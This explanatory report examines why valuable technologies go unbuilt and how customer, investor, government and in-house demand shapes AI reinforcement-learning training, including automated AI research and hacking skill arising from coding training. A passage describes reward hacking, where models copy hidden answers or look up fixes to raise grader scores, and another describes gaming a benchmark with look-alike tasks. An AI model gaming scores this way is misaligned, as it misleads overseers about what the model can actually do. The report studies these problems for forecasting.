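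AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials for Covid vaccines would have been worth $1–10 trillion and saved between 100,000 and a million lives. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study estimating that they would have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. If each Covid death took away about ten years of life, that would be roughly 70,000 to 580,000 deaths, which overlaps with AI Impacts' range. Both estimates depend on factories being able to supply the doses sooner. Researchers would also have needed time to prepare a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose.

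Vaccine makers had less to gain than these totals suggest. Pfizer and Moderna could sell about as many doses whether approval came in October or December, and a company that infected volunteers without permission might have lost its standing with doctors and regulators. The ethics committees that review medical research had even less reason to take the risk. People blame a committee when a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but not for the deaths a faster trial would have prevented. Even so, researchers run challenge trials for other diseases. PharmaVoice reports that about 30 begin each year, or 2% of infectious-disease studies.

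Human cloning is a weaker example of restraint than it first appears. In 1996 Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult ewe's cell, and it seemed that someone might soon clone a person. A few infertile couples and bereaved parents would have paid for it. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, advertised the service for as much as $200,000 and announced a birth in 2002, but never produced any evidence. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001, and many other countries have also banned it.

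But the bans on human cloning may have stopped something that few people wanted and nobody could do safely. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts, and in 2018 Chinese researchers reported two live births from 79 cloned embryos implanted in 21 monkeys. A doctor who offered cloning to people would have had to improve on such results by experimenting on human pregnancies. The market was also small, because fertility treatment and donated eggs or sperm already help most of the people who might consider cloning. AI Impacts has no entry for cloning, and any estimate of the value lost would probably be far below its figures for the other cases.

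### Costs added by regulation

Nuclear power stations have supplied electricity since the 1950s, and they provide about 70% of France's electricity and about 20% of the United States'. According to AI Impacts' study of nuclear power, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The study attributes this mainly to safety rules that became stricter every few years, sometimes while a plant was half built. Apart from two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, nobody has completed an American reactor begun since 1978.

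To estimate the value forgone, AI Impacts supposes that better regulation would make nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than electricity from coal. The country generates about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. If a fifth of that moved from coal to nuclear, the saving would be

0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year.

Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. But American companies replaced most of the coal plants they closed between 2010 and 2022 with natural gas, and AI Impacts finds that replacing gas with nuclear would directly save almost no money. The switch would prevent about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion of climate damage a year, but electricity companies earn nothing for preventing either.

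Other countries chose more openly to give up nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its four plants. A later Italian government put the total cost at more than €50 billion. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its plants. AI Impacts cites an estimate that shutting half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. Avoiding nuclear waste and accidents saved about $0.2 billion a year.

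How much of this was a mistake depends on how dangerous radiation is. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts gives its impression that scientists mostly don't support the American regulator's model of how radiation affects health. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, defend the existing safety limits against critics who want to loosen them so that nuclear plants can power AI. Demand also played a part in the United States, where electricity use grew by about 7% a year before 1973 and much more slowly afterwards, and utilities cancelled dozens of reactors they no longer needed.

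Regulation can also raise future costs by stopping construction. Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make something as they make more of it. If each doubling of the total number built cuts the cost by 20%, the 64th reactor costs about a quarter as much as the first. An industry that stops after four reactors only gets the cost down to 64% of the first. AI Impacts thinks that American nuclear power got stuck in roughly this way, and South Korea, which kept building, now pays about a quarter as much for a plant as the United States does. Technology companies may change this by becoming buyers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes them signing contracts with established utilities and partnering with start-ups that are developing small and advanced reactors.

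### Face recognition and Clearview AI

Fast Company Middle East reports that Google and Facebook had both built tools that could name a stranger from a photograph, years before anyone sold one to the police. Neither company released its tool. In 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, called this the one technology that Google had held back, because people could use it "in a very bad way" (*The New York Times*, quoted by the technology blog Pixel Envy). Google bought the face-recognition start-up PittPatt that year, and Facebook bought another, Face.com, in 2012, which removed two possible sellers from the market. Kashmir Hill, a *Times* reporter, says in the Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023) that technology companies had all agreed nobody should build such an app.

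Clearview AI, a small New York start-up, built a face-matching tool anyway. Its technical founder, Hoan Ton-That, collected photographs that people had posted online. Venmo, a payment service, displayed real transactions on its home page, with links to users' profile pictures. Ton-That wrote a program that visited the page every few seconds and copied the pictures, which yielded millions of faces. The company took many more from Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. It could draw on published research for the matching software. Peter Thiel invested $200,000 early on. Hill told EFF, a digital-rights organisation, that Clearview's achievement was "more of an ethical breakthrough than a technological breakthrough".

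Clearview AI's founders built a facial recognition app before they knew who would buy it. They used an early version to check ticket buyers for a party celebrating Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. They then offered it to the Hungarian government for border control, telling officials they had adjusted it to recognise people who worked with George Soros's foundations. But their best customers were American police forces. Officers said they had used the app in cases of shoplifting, fraud, murder and child sexual exploitation, according to the *Times* report that Schneier (2020) quotes in *Clearview AI and Facial Recognition*. Clearview said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the app in the year to January 2020. It had about three billion images then and has since passed 30 billion.

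Google's decision therefore seems to have delayed face search by about eight years, from 2011 to 2019. The real delay was probably shorter, because a tool released in 2011 would have been much less accurate. Research on recognising other kinds of images continued throughout, so a good face-search tool kept getting cheaper to build, even though the two companies that could most easily have built one didn't.

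Police contracts were worth far more to Clearview than to Google. Google, with billions of users, could lose more from a privacy scandal than it would earn from police departments, whereas Clearview had no other business to protect. The largest firms' restraint kept facial recognition search off the market only until a newcomer could afford to build it and had found buyers. One case can't show that this always happens, but the same difference in incentives exists wherever a well-known company refuses to sell something that a newcomer could make.

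After Hill revealed what Clearview was doing, the large companies could do little about it. Google sent a letter demanding that Clearview delete the photographs. Newcomb (2020) reported that Twitter wanted Clearview to stop collecting material and delete what it already had. None of the companies sued, and as far as Hill knows, Clearview did not change its methods.

Laws had more effect. Privacy regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia found that Clearview had broken the law by collecting images of people's faces without consent. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get people's permission before using their biometric data. The owner of Madison Square Garden scans visitors at its New York venues to keep out lawyers whose firms have sued it, but because of the Illinois law it can't do this at its theatre in Chicago. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under the same law by agreeing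 not to sell access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

Other businesses have partly filled that gap. PimEyes and similar websites let the public search for a face, sometimes for free. Clearview still has government customers. Kimery (2026) found in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs was using the software months before it announced plans to buy six accounts for missing-person investigations. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company is still contesting a fine in Britain and told a tribunal that an order to delete data could end its business.

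Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since reconsidered its position. In June 2026 *WIRED* found inactive face-recognition software in Meta's smart-glasses app, which was on more than 50 million phones. Meta removed the code a day later and described the feature as exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). More than 70 advocacy groups had already urged the company to drop the idea, PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) reports. So public pressure still restrains Meta 15 years after Schmidt's remark, even though the capability has been on sale for much of that time.

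### What a list of unbuilt technologies can show

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* finds cases by brainstorming, asking people for suggestions and searching what others have written, and then investigates the promising ones. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint succeeds. The list would look the same whether people had resisted ten of 20 tempting technologies or ten of 1,000.

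Many other unbuilt technologies may have gone unnoticed. *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, points out that abandoned projects leave few records, while dangerous weapons that governments built are hard to forget. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Maas's many examples include radiological weapons that three countries gave up, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered. But some of the projects he describes ended because of cost, bureaucratic rivalry or political upheaval, which wouldn't necessarily stop the next developer.

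The date of the list matters too. A 1990 list would have included video calling as a technology the public had rejected. Some of today's unbuilt technologies may also be built later, and nobody can yet say which.

AI Impacts' biggest doubt is how much of a technology's value its developers could have captured. A technology worth $1 trillion to the world may be worth only $10 billion to anyone in a position to build it, and declining $10 billion takes less restraint. The large totals for geoengineering and challenge trials therefore probably overstate the temptation to pursue them. AI Impacts expects AI companies to capture more of the value they create, and cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI as a sign that investors agree.

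### Entry costs and the case of AI

A developer that declines to build a capability delays it until the next willing developer can afford to build it. By the build-lag formula, a newcomer with a sixteenth of today's cost to spend must wait two years if costs halve every six months, and 40 years if they halve every ten years. Nuclear plants are near the slow end, and their builders also need large sites and government licences. Clearview needed little more than a few programmers, some servers and photographs copied from websites to build its face-recognition tool.

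AI starts out expensive but gets cheaper quickly. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading training run at $500 million, so only a few companies could be the first to build a new capability. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, the same result costs about $2 million five years later. An agreement among the largest companies might therefore hold for a year or two, but many more developers would have to join it after that. The companies would also struggle to stop the fall in cost. American reactors stayed expensive partly because nobody was building them, but language models get cheaper to train even if no company sells the skill in question, since developers keep improving their methods for other products.

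In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for spam and false news. In August two researchers from Brown University published their own version, which they said took about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the original in November. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so nobody had much reason to enforce the delay, but the episode is an early example of how cheaply a newcomer could copy a model that its developer had held back.

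Maas identifies other features that made restraint easier in the past and that AI mostly lacks. It's easier to abandon a technology if developers must work for many years before they can sell anything, if one institution controls the whole project, or if the public strongly dislikes it. AI companies earn money from each model while they develop the next, and several of them compete.

People who think restraint is possible can reply that these are mostly reasons to rely on law instead of voluntary promises. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that governments already restrict uranium enrichment, new medicines and even hairdressing. It proposes monitoring the large data centres that train advanced models, since few individuals own dozens of top-end AI chips. The face-recognition case partly supports this reply.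 The Illinois law still prevents Madison Square Garden's owner from scanning visitors in Chicago, whereas Google's refusal did not stop Clearview.

The other reading is that restraint mostly delays a technology. Video calls, face search and GPT-2 all arrived once costs had fallen or a newcomer was willing to go ahead, and most of the technologies that remain unbuilt either stayed expensive or were never shown to be safe. This seems the better default assumption for AI when the only obstacle is one company's policy. A law that covered every developer could delay a capability for longer, but only if officials could enforce it. AI Impacts warns that inspectors might struggle to tell a data centre training a powerful model from one updating a search engine.

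A partial success might also be less useful for AI than it was for nuclear power. Italians avoid most of the local risk of reactors by not building any, even if France does. But if one AI system could cause harm worldwide, a ban in Italy would not protect Italians from a system built in France.

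## How buyers' money shapes what AI models are trained to do

Most AI skills that customers want are neither banned nor boycotted. But before a company can sell one, somebody has to turn the customers' work into training exercises for a model. Buyers influence a model mainly by affecting which exercises people think are worth making.

A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model some ability at almost anything people write about, including things nobody would pay for. Developers then strengthen chosen skills with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. An RL environment is the simulated workplace or program in which the model attempts the task.

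*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) points out that people have to make most RL tasks from scratch, whereas pre-training could draw on the whole internet. It also reports that OpenAI's flagship models improved for 18 months even though they all started from the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If so, the improvement came from what OpenAI chose to train them on afterwards and how much computing power it used.

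### Choosing a market and copying the work

Companies often announce which markets they have chosen. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu introduced Google's new flagship as a model for coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defence. OpenAI built a test called GDPval from more than 1,000 tasks in 44 occupations, chosen from sectors that make up more than 5% of the economy, regardless of the work's scientific interest.

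The developer then needs to know how people do the job. Barber and Denain studied this for the research group Epoch AI in January 2026, with help from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build environments. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, can make training tasks from what its users do. Other developers have formed partnerships, for example Anthropic with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think these partners probably help design the tasks. Some companies refuse to cooperate. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent and blocked most other agents from its site, so a developer that wants to train a model to shop there may have to build an imitation of the site.

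More than 35 start-ups now sell such imitations, according to Kourabi and Patel. Most have fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Programmers build the copy of the website or office program. Doctors, lawyers or bankers, often hired through staffing firms such as Mercor and Surge, write the tasks, the expected answers and the scoring rules. Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies. OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more in total.

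AI companies also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Vendors often don't know what a customer does with the environments it buys. A forecaster who tracks this market will therefore see only some of what the companies are training for.

### A spreadsheet task from prompt to changed model

In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the model must use a copy of Excel to make a pivot table (a summary that groups and adds up data) showing revenue by region. The details below are invented, but the steps are typical.

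Suppose the sheet lists 5,000 sales, and some rows give a city but leave the region blank. The model is prompted to calculate total revenue in each region. It reads the sheet and issues commands, such as selecting cells or inserting a table, and the imitation program carries them out and returns the result. When the model finishes, a scoring program, called the grader, compares its table with a correct one that the task's author made beforehand. The grader gives a score of 1 if the tables match and 0 otherwise.

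The model makes 64 separate attempts, and 16 of them are correct, so the average score is 0.25. A common training algorithm called GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

The standard deviation here is 0.433, so a correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and a failed one −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the steps in correct attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If most of the correct attempts filled in the missing regions first, the model will do that more often with other sheets too, even though nobody gave it that rule.

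Training on one task changes the model very little, so the developer repeats the process with thousands of tasks, checks the model on spreadsheets it hasn't seen, and sells the improved version. Companies advertise that new models are better at spreadsheets or slides, and Kourabi and Patel attribute these gains directly to extra RL training.

If all 64 attempts at a task fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts before they would use a task. So reinforcement learning can turn an occasional success into a reliable skill, but it can't teach a task the model never gets right, however much customers would pay. The developer would first have to train the model on easier versions, show it worked examples, or wait for a better pre-trained model. Demand had a similar limit in vaccine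 research, where new policies moved existing candidates into clinical trials but had no visible effect on earlier research.

### What the training costs

Barber and Denain collected prices from people who buy and sell environments. The market is private and the sample is small, so the figures are rough.

| Item | Typical price in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
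| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200–2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| Computing used to train on one task | About $2,400 |
| A vendor's contract with one developer | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price |

The computing figure comes from Mechanize, a start-up that sells environments and so benefits if developers believe that cheap tasks waste expensive computing. The argument is still reasonable, because even a $2,000 task costs less than the computing spent on it.

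At these prices, adding a narrow office skill to an existing model would cost an estimated $2 million: $300,000 for a detailed copy of one program, $500,000 for 500 tasks at $1,000 each, and $1.2 million for computing. The developer could recover this from 10,000 customers who each paid an extra $200. The network-probing system in the build-lag example cost $1 billion because it required a new leading model. Once a suitable model exists, targeted training (training on tasks chosen to improve one particular skill) is so much cheaper that weak demand should seldom delay a skill for long.

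Total spending on environments is also small. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The figures are for different companies, but the first is only about 5% of the second. Spending on environments matters more than its size suggests because it helps determine what the computing is used for.

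Vendors can sell the same tasks to several developers, which spreads skills quickly. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge also sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments greatly improved two of the companies' models. If a company decides not to train a skill, its rivals may still buy the tasks that teach it, unless the company pays four or five times as much for exclusive rights and leaves the tasks unused.

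Developers may find it particularly easy to buy a higher score on a published test. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that a developer could read METR's descriptions of its tasks and pay vendors to make similar ones. The model's measured time horizon would then rise faster than its ability at other work. Forecasters who see a sudden gain on a well-known test should check whether the model also improved on tasks that the developer could not have paid vendors to imitate.

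### Why a skill must be valuable and easy to score

One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Both conditions are necessary, and several kinds of work meet only one.

| Work | Value to customers | How a grader scores it | Use in training by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | High | Runs the software's tests | Plentiful |
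| Mathematics problems | Low for most buyers | Compares the final answer | Plentiful, possibly shrinking |
| Updating customer records | High | Checks the record | Growing fast |
| Designing software well | High | Has no clear test | Difficult |
| Biology experiments | High | Needs laboratory results | Early and expensive |

Developers trained models on mathematics early because answers are easy to check. But one interviewee thought that training on mathematics might now be shrinking, and another said that it improves other skills less than training on coding does. Training on coding has kept growing because it is in great demand and programmers had already written many of the tests used for scoring. SWE-rebench, for example, started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software and kept only those that made at least one failing test pass without breaking anything else. After this and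 other filters, 21,336 usable tasks remained, or about one in 21, and nobody had to write them by hand. Demand for code with good tests is strong, and Kourabi and Patel believe it has led companies to buy failed start-ups for their private code.

Training on office work is now growing because it also meets both conditions. Businesses spend a lot on people who file expense reports and update records, and a program can easily check whether the right record has changed. The founder who described the rule expected this kind of training to "explode" in 2026.

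Scoring can be expensive even when it's possible. For one task, the cost is roughly

cost = making the task + computing + (number of attempts × cost of scoring each attempt).

Suppose a model attempts a coding task 64 times. Making the task costs $1,000, computing costs $2,400, and running the tests costs almost nothing, so the total is about $3,400. A biology experiment can cost from hundreds to thousands of dollars. If each attempt at a biology task needs a $500 experiment, scoring adds $32,000 and the total is about ten times as high. Customers would need to value the biological skill about ten times as much to justify the same amount of training. The results may also take days, so the model learns slowly. Better training methods could reduce the number of attempts, but each experiment would still take as long.

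Developers can score less clear-cut work with rubrics, which are lists of points that a human or another model checks. Vendors already have experts write rubrics for medicine and law, and spending has also picked up in music, photography and design. But rubrics are less reliable than software tests. An essay might score well for mentioning five considerations when a good editor would have cut three.

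Training on a precise score can still produce unwanted behavior, because models sometimes find ways to raise their scores without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that is supposed to fix a bug might look up the solution online or find a later version of the code that already contains the fix. If the author of the spreadsheet task left the correct table on a hidden sheet, the model could copy it and score 1, and training would make it more likely to search for hidden answers, which no customer wants. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become better behaved over the previous year.

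The two conditions also help with forecasting dangerous capabilities. AI companies are unlikely to train models specifically to give advice on making a pathogen, because that advice has no open market and checking whether it works would require a laboratory. A model might still learn some of the skill from pre-training or from exercises in ordinary biology.

### Investors and governments

Investors also shape training by paying for capabilities that nobody can sell yet, in return for a share of what customers may spend later. Kourabi and Patel describe small firms that train custom models for businesses, often at a loss, for about a fifth of what OpenAI's service would cost. The two also think Anthropic encourages a large number of vendors of training environments partly because investors will then cover some of the vendors' costs.

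Investors can also pay for the scoring. Periodic Labs, which raised $300 million in 2025, is building a physical laboratory so that it can train an AI scientist on the results of real experiments. Medra, another start-up, plans a laboratory with hundreds of robots that would supply biological data to AI companies. A skill that is too expensive to score today may become trainable because somebody expects a large market and builds the equipment. A forecaster who found few customers for AI scientists in 2026 and relied on current sales could badly underestimate the effort going into the capability.

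Governments buy AI mainly for ordinary administration, but defence and intelligence agencies also want capabilities that few businesses need. In 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If each training task costs $2,000, plus $2,400 for computing, $200 million would pay for about 45,000 tasks, nearly twice the 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train one of its models. The contracts cover much more than training, so the real number will be far smaller, but even a fraction of one contract could pay to train a model in a specialised skill.

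Government customers have already changed how some models behave. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude, built for American national security agencies, that refuse less often when given classified material. An agency with years of labelled satellite images could also supply correct answers for scoring a model's output, which commercial developers may lack. The public can see a contract's maximum value but usually not the tasks it pays for, and intelligence agencies may not disclose the contract at all. Government demand is therefore one of the hardest parts of a forecast to estimate.

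### AI companies as their own customers

An AI company may want a capability for its own use. The most important example of this own-use demand is automated AI research. If OpenAI spends $19 billion a year on computing for research and development, a system that made this spending 10% more productive would be worth about $1.9 billion a year to the company, even if OpenAI never sold it. That is 38 times the market for the network-probing system.

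Parts of AI research are also easy to score. In one popular exercise, the model trains a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, and the score is the time it takes. Prime Intellect, which runs a public collection of environments, has offered bounties for tasks of this kind, and Google's researchers have sought machine-learning tasks from vendors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a rise from about 20% success in 2024 to nearly perfect scores 15 months later on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce published results from the original code and data. Choosing a research question that will matter in two years is much harder to score, because developers can't wait two years for each attempt.

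The best outside evidence about AI developers' use of their own models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 staff members. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI.

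METR's public estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks.

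Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information could accelerate other developers. The public therefore has a credible conclusion but only part of the argument for it. This is a general problem with own-use demand, because a company that discovers how to speed up its research has a strong commercial reason to keep that secret.

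Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger effect on researchers. A model's capability depends on the computing used to train it and on how efficiently the developer's methods use that computing. If each contributes one unit of progress a year, raising the total from two units to four without buying computing any faster would require the methods to contribute three units, so they would have to improve three times as fast.

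Researchers need computing to test their ideas too. If their labour and their experiments matter equally, then

research output ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments).

If labour and computing matter equally, tripling output with the same computing takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold improvement in methods, which implies four to nine times as much labour, and then raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put the gain at about 12 times. Such reports deserve some caution. In a METR trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge how much time they save. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally, which is a guess.

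Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which roughly means that progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and that AI is plausibly the reason. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR's reviewers thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold, but they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the acceleration threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

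Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. But a few weeks later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported an interview in which Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities.

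These accounts can both be true. If writing code takes up 20% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project moves only about 1.2 times as fast. Google could therefore automate much of its coding without speeding up its research much overall. Anthropic may have automated more of the research or measured the speedup differently. Google may also have progressed between October and late November. Incentives could also matter, because a company has reason to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in an interview.

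OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks more direct signs of the company's own use of AI, including how much its staff use coding agents relative to the cost of human labour, how many experiments they run and how they spend their time. OpenAI says the agents speed up research, but unevenly. If several companies regularly published such figures in the same form, forecasters could use them to see that a company valued automated research well before it had anything to sell.

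### What a forecast based on customers would miss

A forecaster who looked only at customer demand would probably have predicted that AI models would get better at spreadsheets and coding, because businesses want both and software can score both. The forecast might still have predicted the coding gains too late, because AI companies also want better coding for their own research. A larger problem is that it would overlook automated AI research. Few outsiders could use a system that designs training runs, so its market would look small, but the companies able to build it may value it at billions of dollars a year.

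Sales data also arrive late, because companies can use a model internally before they release it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone could fit a single jump in ability and otherwise steady progress, but that including Anthropic's unreleased models makes the acceleration clear. Even people close to the subject underestimated it, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

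Customers pay for much of the computing that AI companies use for research, but the companies decide how to use it. Todd (2026) describes this link between customers' money and research as a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

Own-use demand could also bring forward capabilities that have hardly any buyers. In the build-lag formula, a capability that costs $1 billion and is worth $50 million arrives after about 2.7 years if efficiency triples each year. If automated research made efficiency improve twice as fast, the cost would fall ninefold each year and the lag would shrink to about 1.4 years. If efficiency improved three times as fast, the lag would be about 11 months. The market would be the same size in all three cases, so a forecaster who estimated it perfectly could still be wrong about the arrival date by more than a year, unless the capability depends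 on laboratory experiments.

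## Hacking skill as a by-product of better coding

A model can also gain a dangerous skill that neither its customers nor the company that trained it wanted. Such a by-product capability comes from training aimed at something else. Hacking is the best-documented candidate. Someone who can read, test and repair software already knows much of what an attacker needs to know. Anthropic measures its models' hacking skill before releasing them.

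An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code or data that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never allowed. Many businesses will pay for help finding flaws so they can fix their own products. Fewer have a use for exploits, though security consultants write them to prove that a flaw is serious.

### The jump in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it offered only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox 147 web browser, and the browser's developer, Mozilla, then fixed them. Anthropic asked both models to turn those flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded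 twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control of the program in 29 more attempts.

Anthropic later set the test at 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes, so 181 successes is a rate of 72%. The test was easier than attacking a real browser, because Anthropic ran only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the defences that normally surround it. Almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models, but *Firefox 147*, a third-party summary of the results, puts its rate of complete exploits at only 4.4%. Much of the jump therefore came from recognising the two most useful flaws and exploiting them reliably, which is still a serious ability because an attacker may need only one flaw.

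A broader test, called OSS-Fuzz after the Google project that supplied the programs, covered both stages of an attack. Anthropic gave each model about 7,000 starting points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, with no hints about where the flaws were, and graded the worst result from 1 (a simple crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully patched programs.

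"We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," Carlini and colleagues write. They attribute the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made it better at repairing flaws. If they are right, companies that paid for better coding also paid for better hacking, even if they didn't want it.

Mythos Preview's jump was clearer in exploiting software flaws than in finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking benchmarks, mostly tests of exploitation, into one score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Companies with access to the model reported far more flaws than usual, but they were also spending much more on looking for them. The maintainers of curl,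 heavily checked software that several AI tools had already scanned, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Older models could already find many flaws, so the ability to find them had probably been improving along with coding for some time.

### The case for deliberate training

Soon after the announcement, an AI researcher outside Anthropic proposed a different explanation: Mythos Preview was probably the first model whose developer had seriously trained it, using reinforcement learning, to attack and defend software. The researcher had no inside information and called the idea highly speculative.

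Hacking would suit that kind of training. Developers can practise on an enormous amount of free software, and a program can usually check whether an attack worked. Carlini and colleagues report that such checks work well for one common class of flaw. They sent Mozilla 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and an automatic tool had confirmed, and all 112 were real. Anthropic had also built hacking tests for its safety assessments and could have turned them into training exercises fairly easily.

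All this shows only that Anthropic could have trained the skill. The researcher's more direct evidence was that Mythos Preview had improved enormously at hacking, a good deal at software engineering and less at most other things. A larger pre-trained model usually brings modest gains in all skills, whereas a large gain in one skill usually means that somebody worked on it.

But success at a long task can rise suddenly even if the underlying skill improves more steadily. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 79% of the time will complete 0.79²⁰, or about 0.9%, of its exploits. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it will complete 67%. Making mistakes about ten times rarer therefore makes complete exploits about 75 times more common. The calculation is only an illustration, because real models can notice a mistake and go back. But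 it suggests that a jump from two successes to 181 is weak evidence of special training, though a tenfold fall in mistakes would still need explaining.

Mythos Preview also improved unusually fast in general. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index, and estimated that its models' scores on that index had recently risen 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the trend. It attributed the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers, but didn't disclose what those advances were. A general advance could have improved hacking along with everything else, but outsiders can't check this.

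The two explanations may also overlap. A company could honestly deny having explicitly trained a model to write exploits even if some of its coding exercises involved repairing security flaws. The difference matters for forecasting because deliberate training is easier to copy. The researcher predicted that developers using existing open models could reach a similar level within about a year by building the right exercises. If the skill depends on general ability instead, they would first need a better model.

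### Claude Opus 5 as a partial test

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, offers a better test. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company intentionally avoided training either Opus 5 or the previous model, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Opus 5, compares both models with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these tests, so the results show what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

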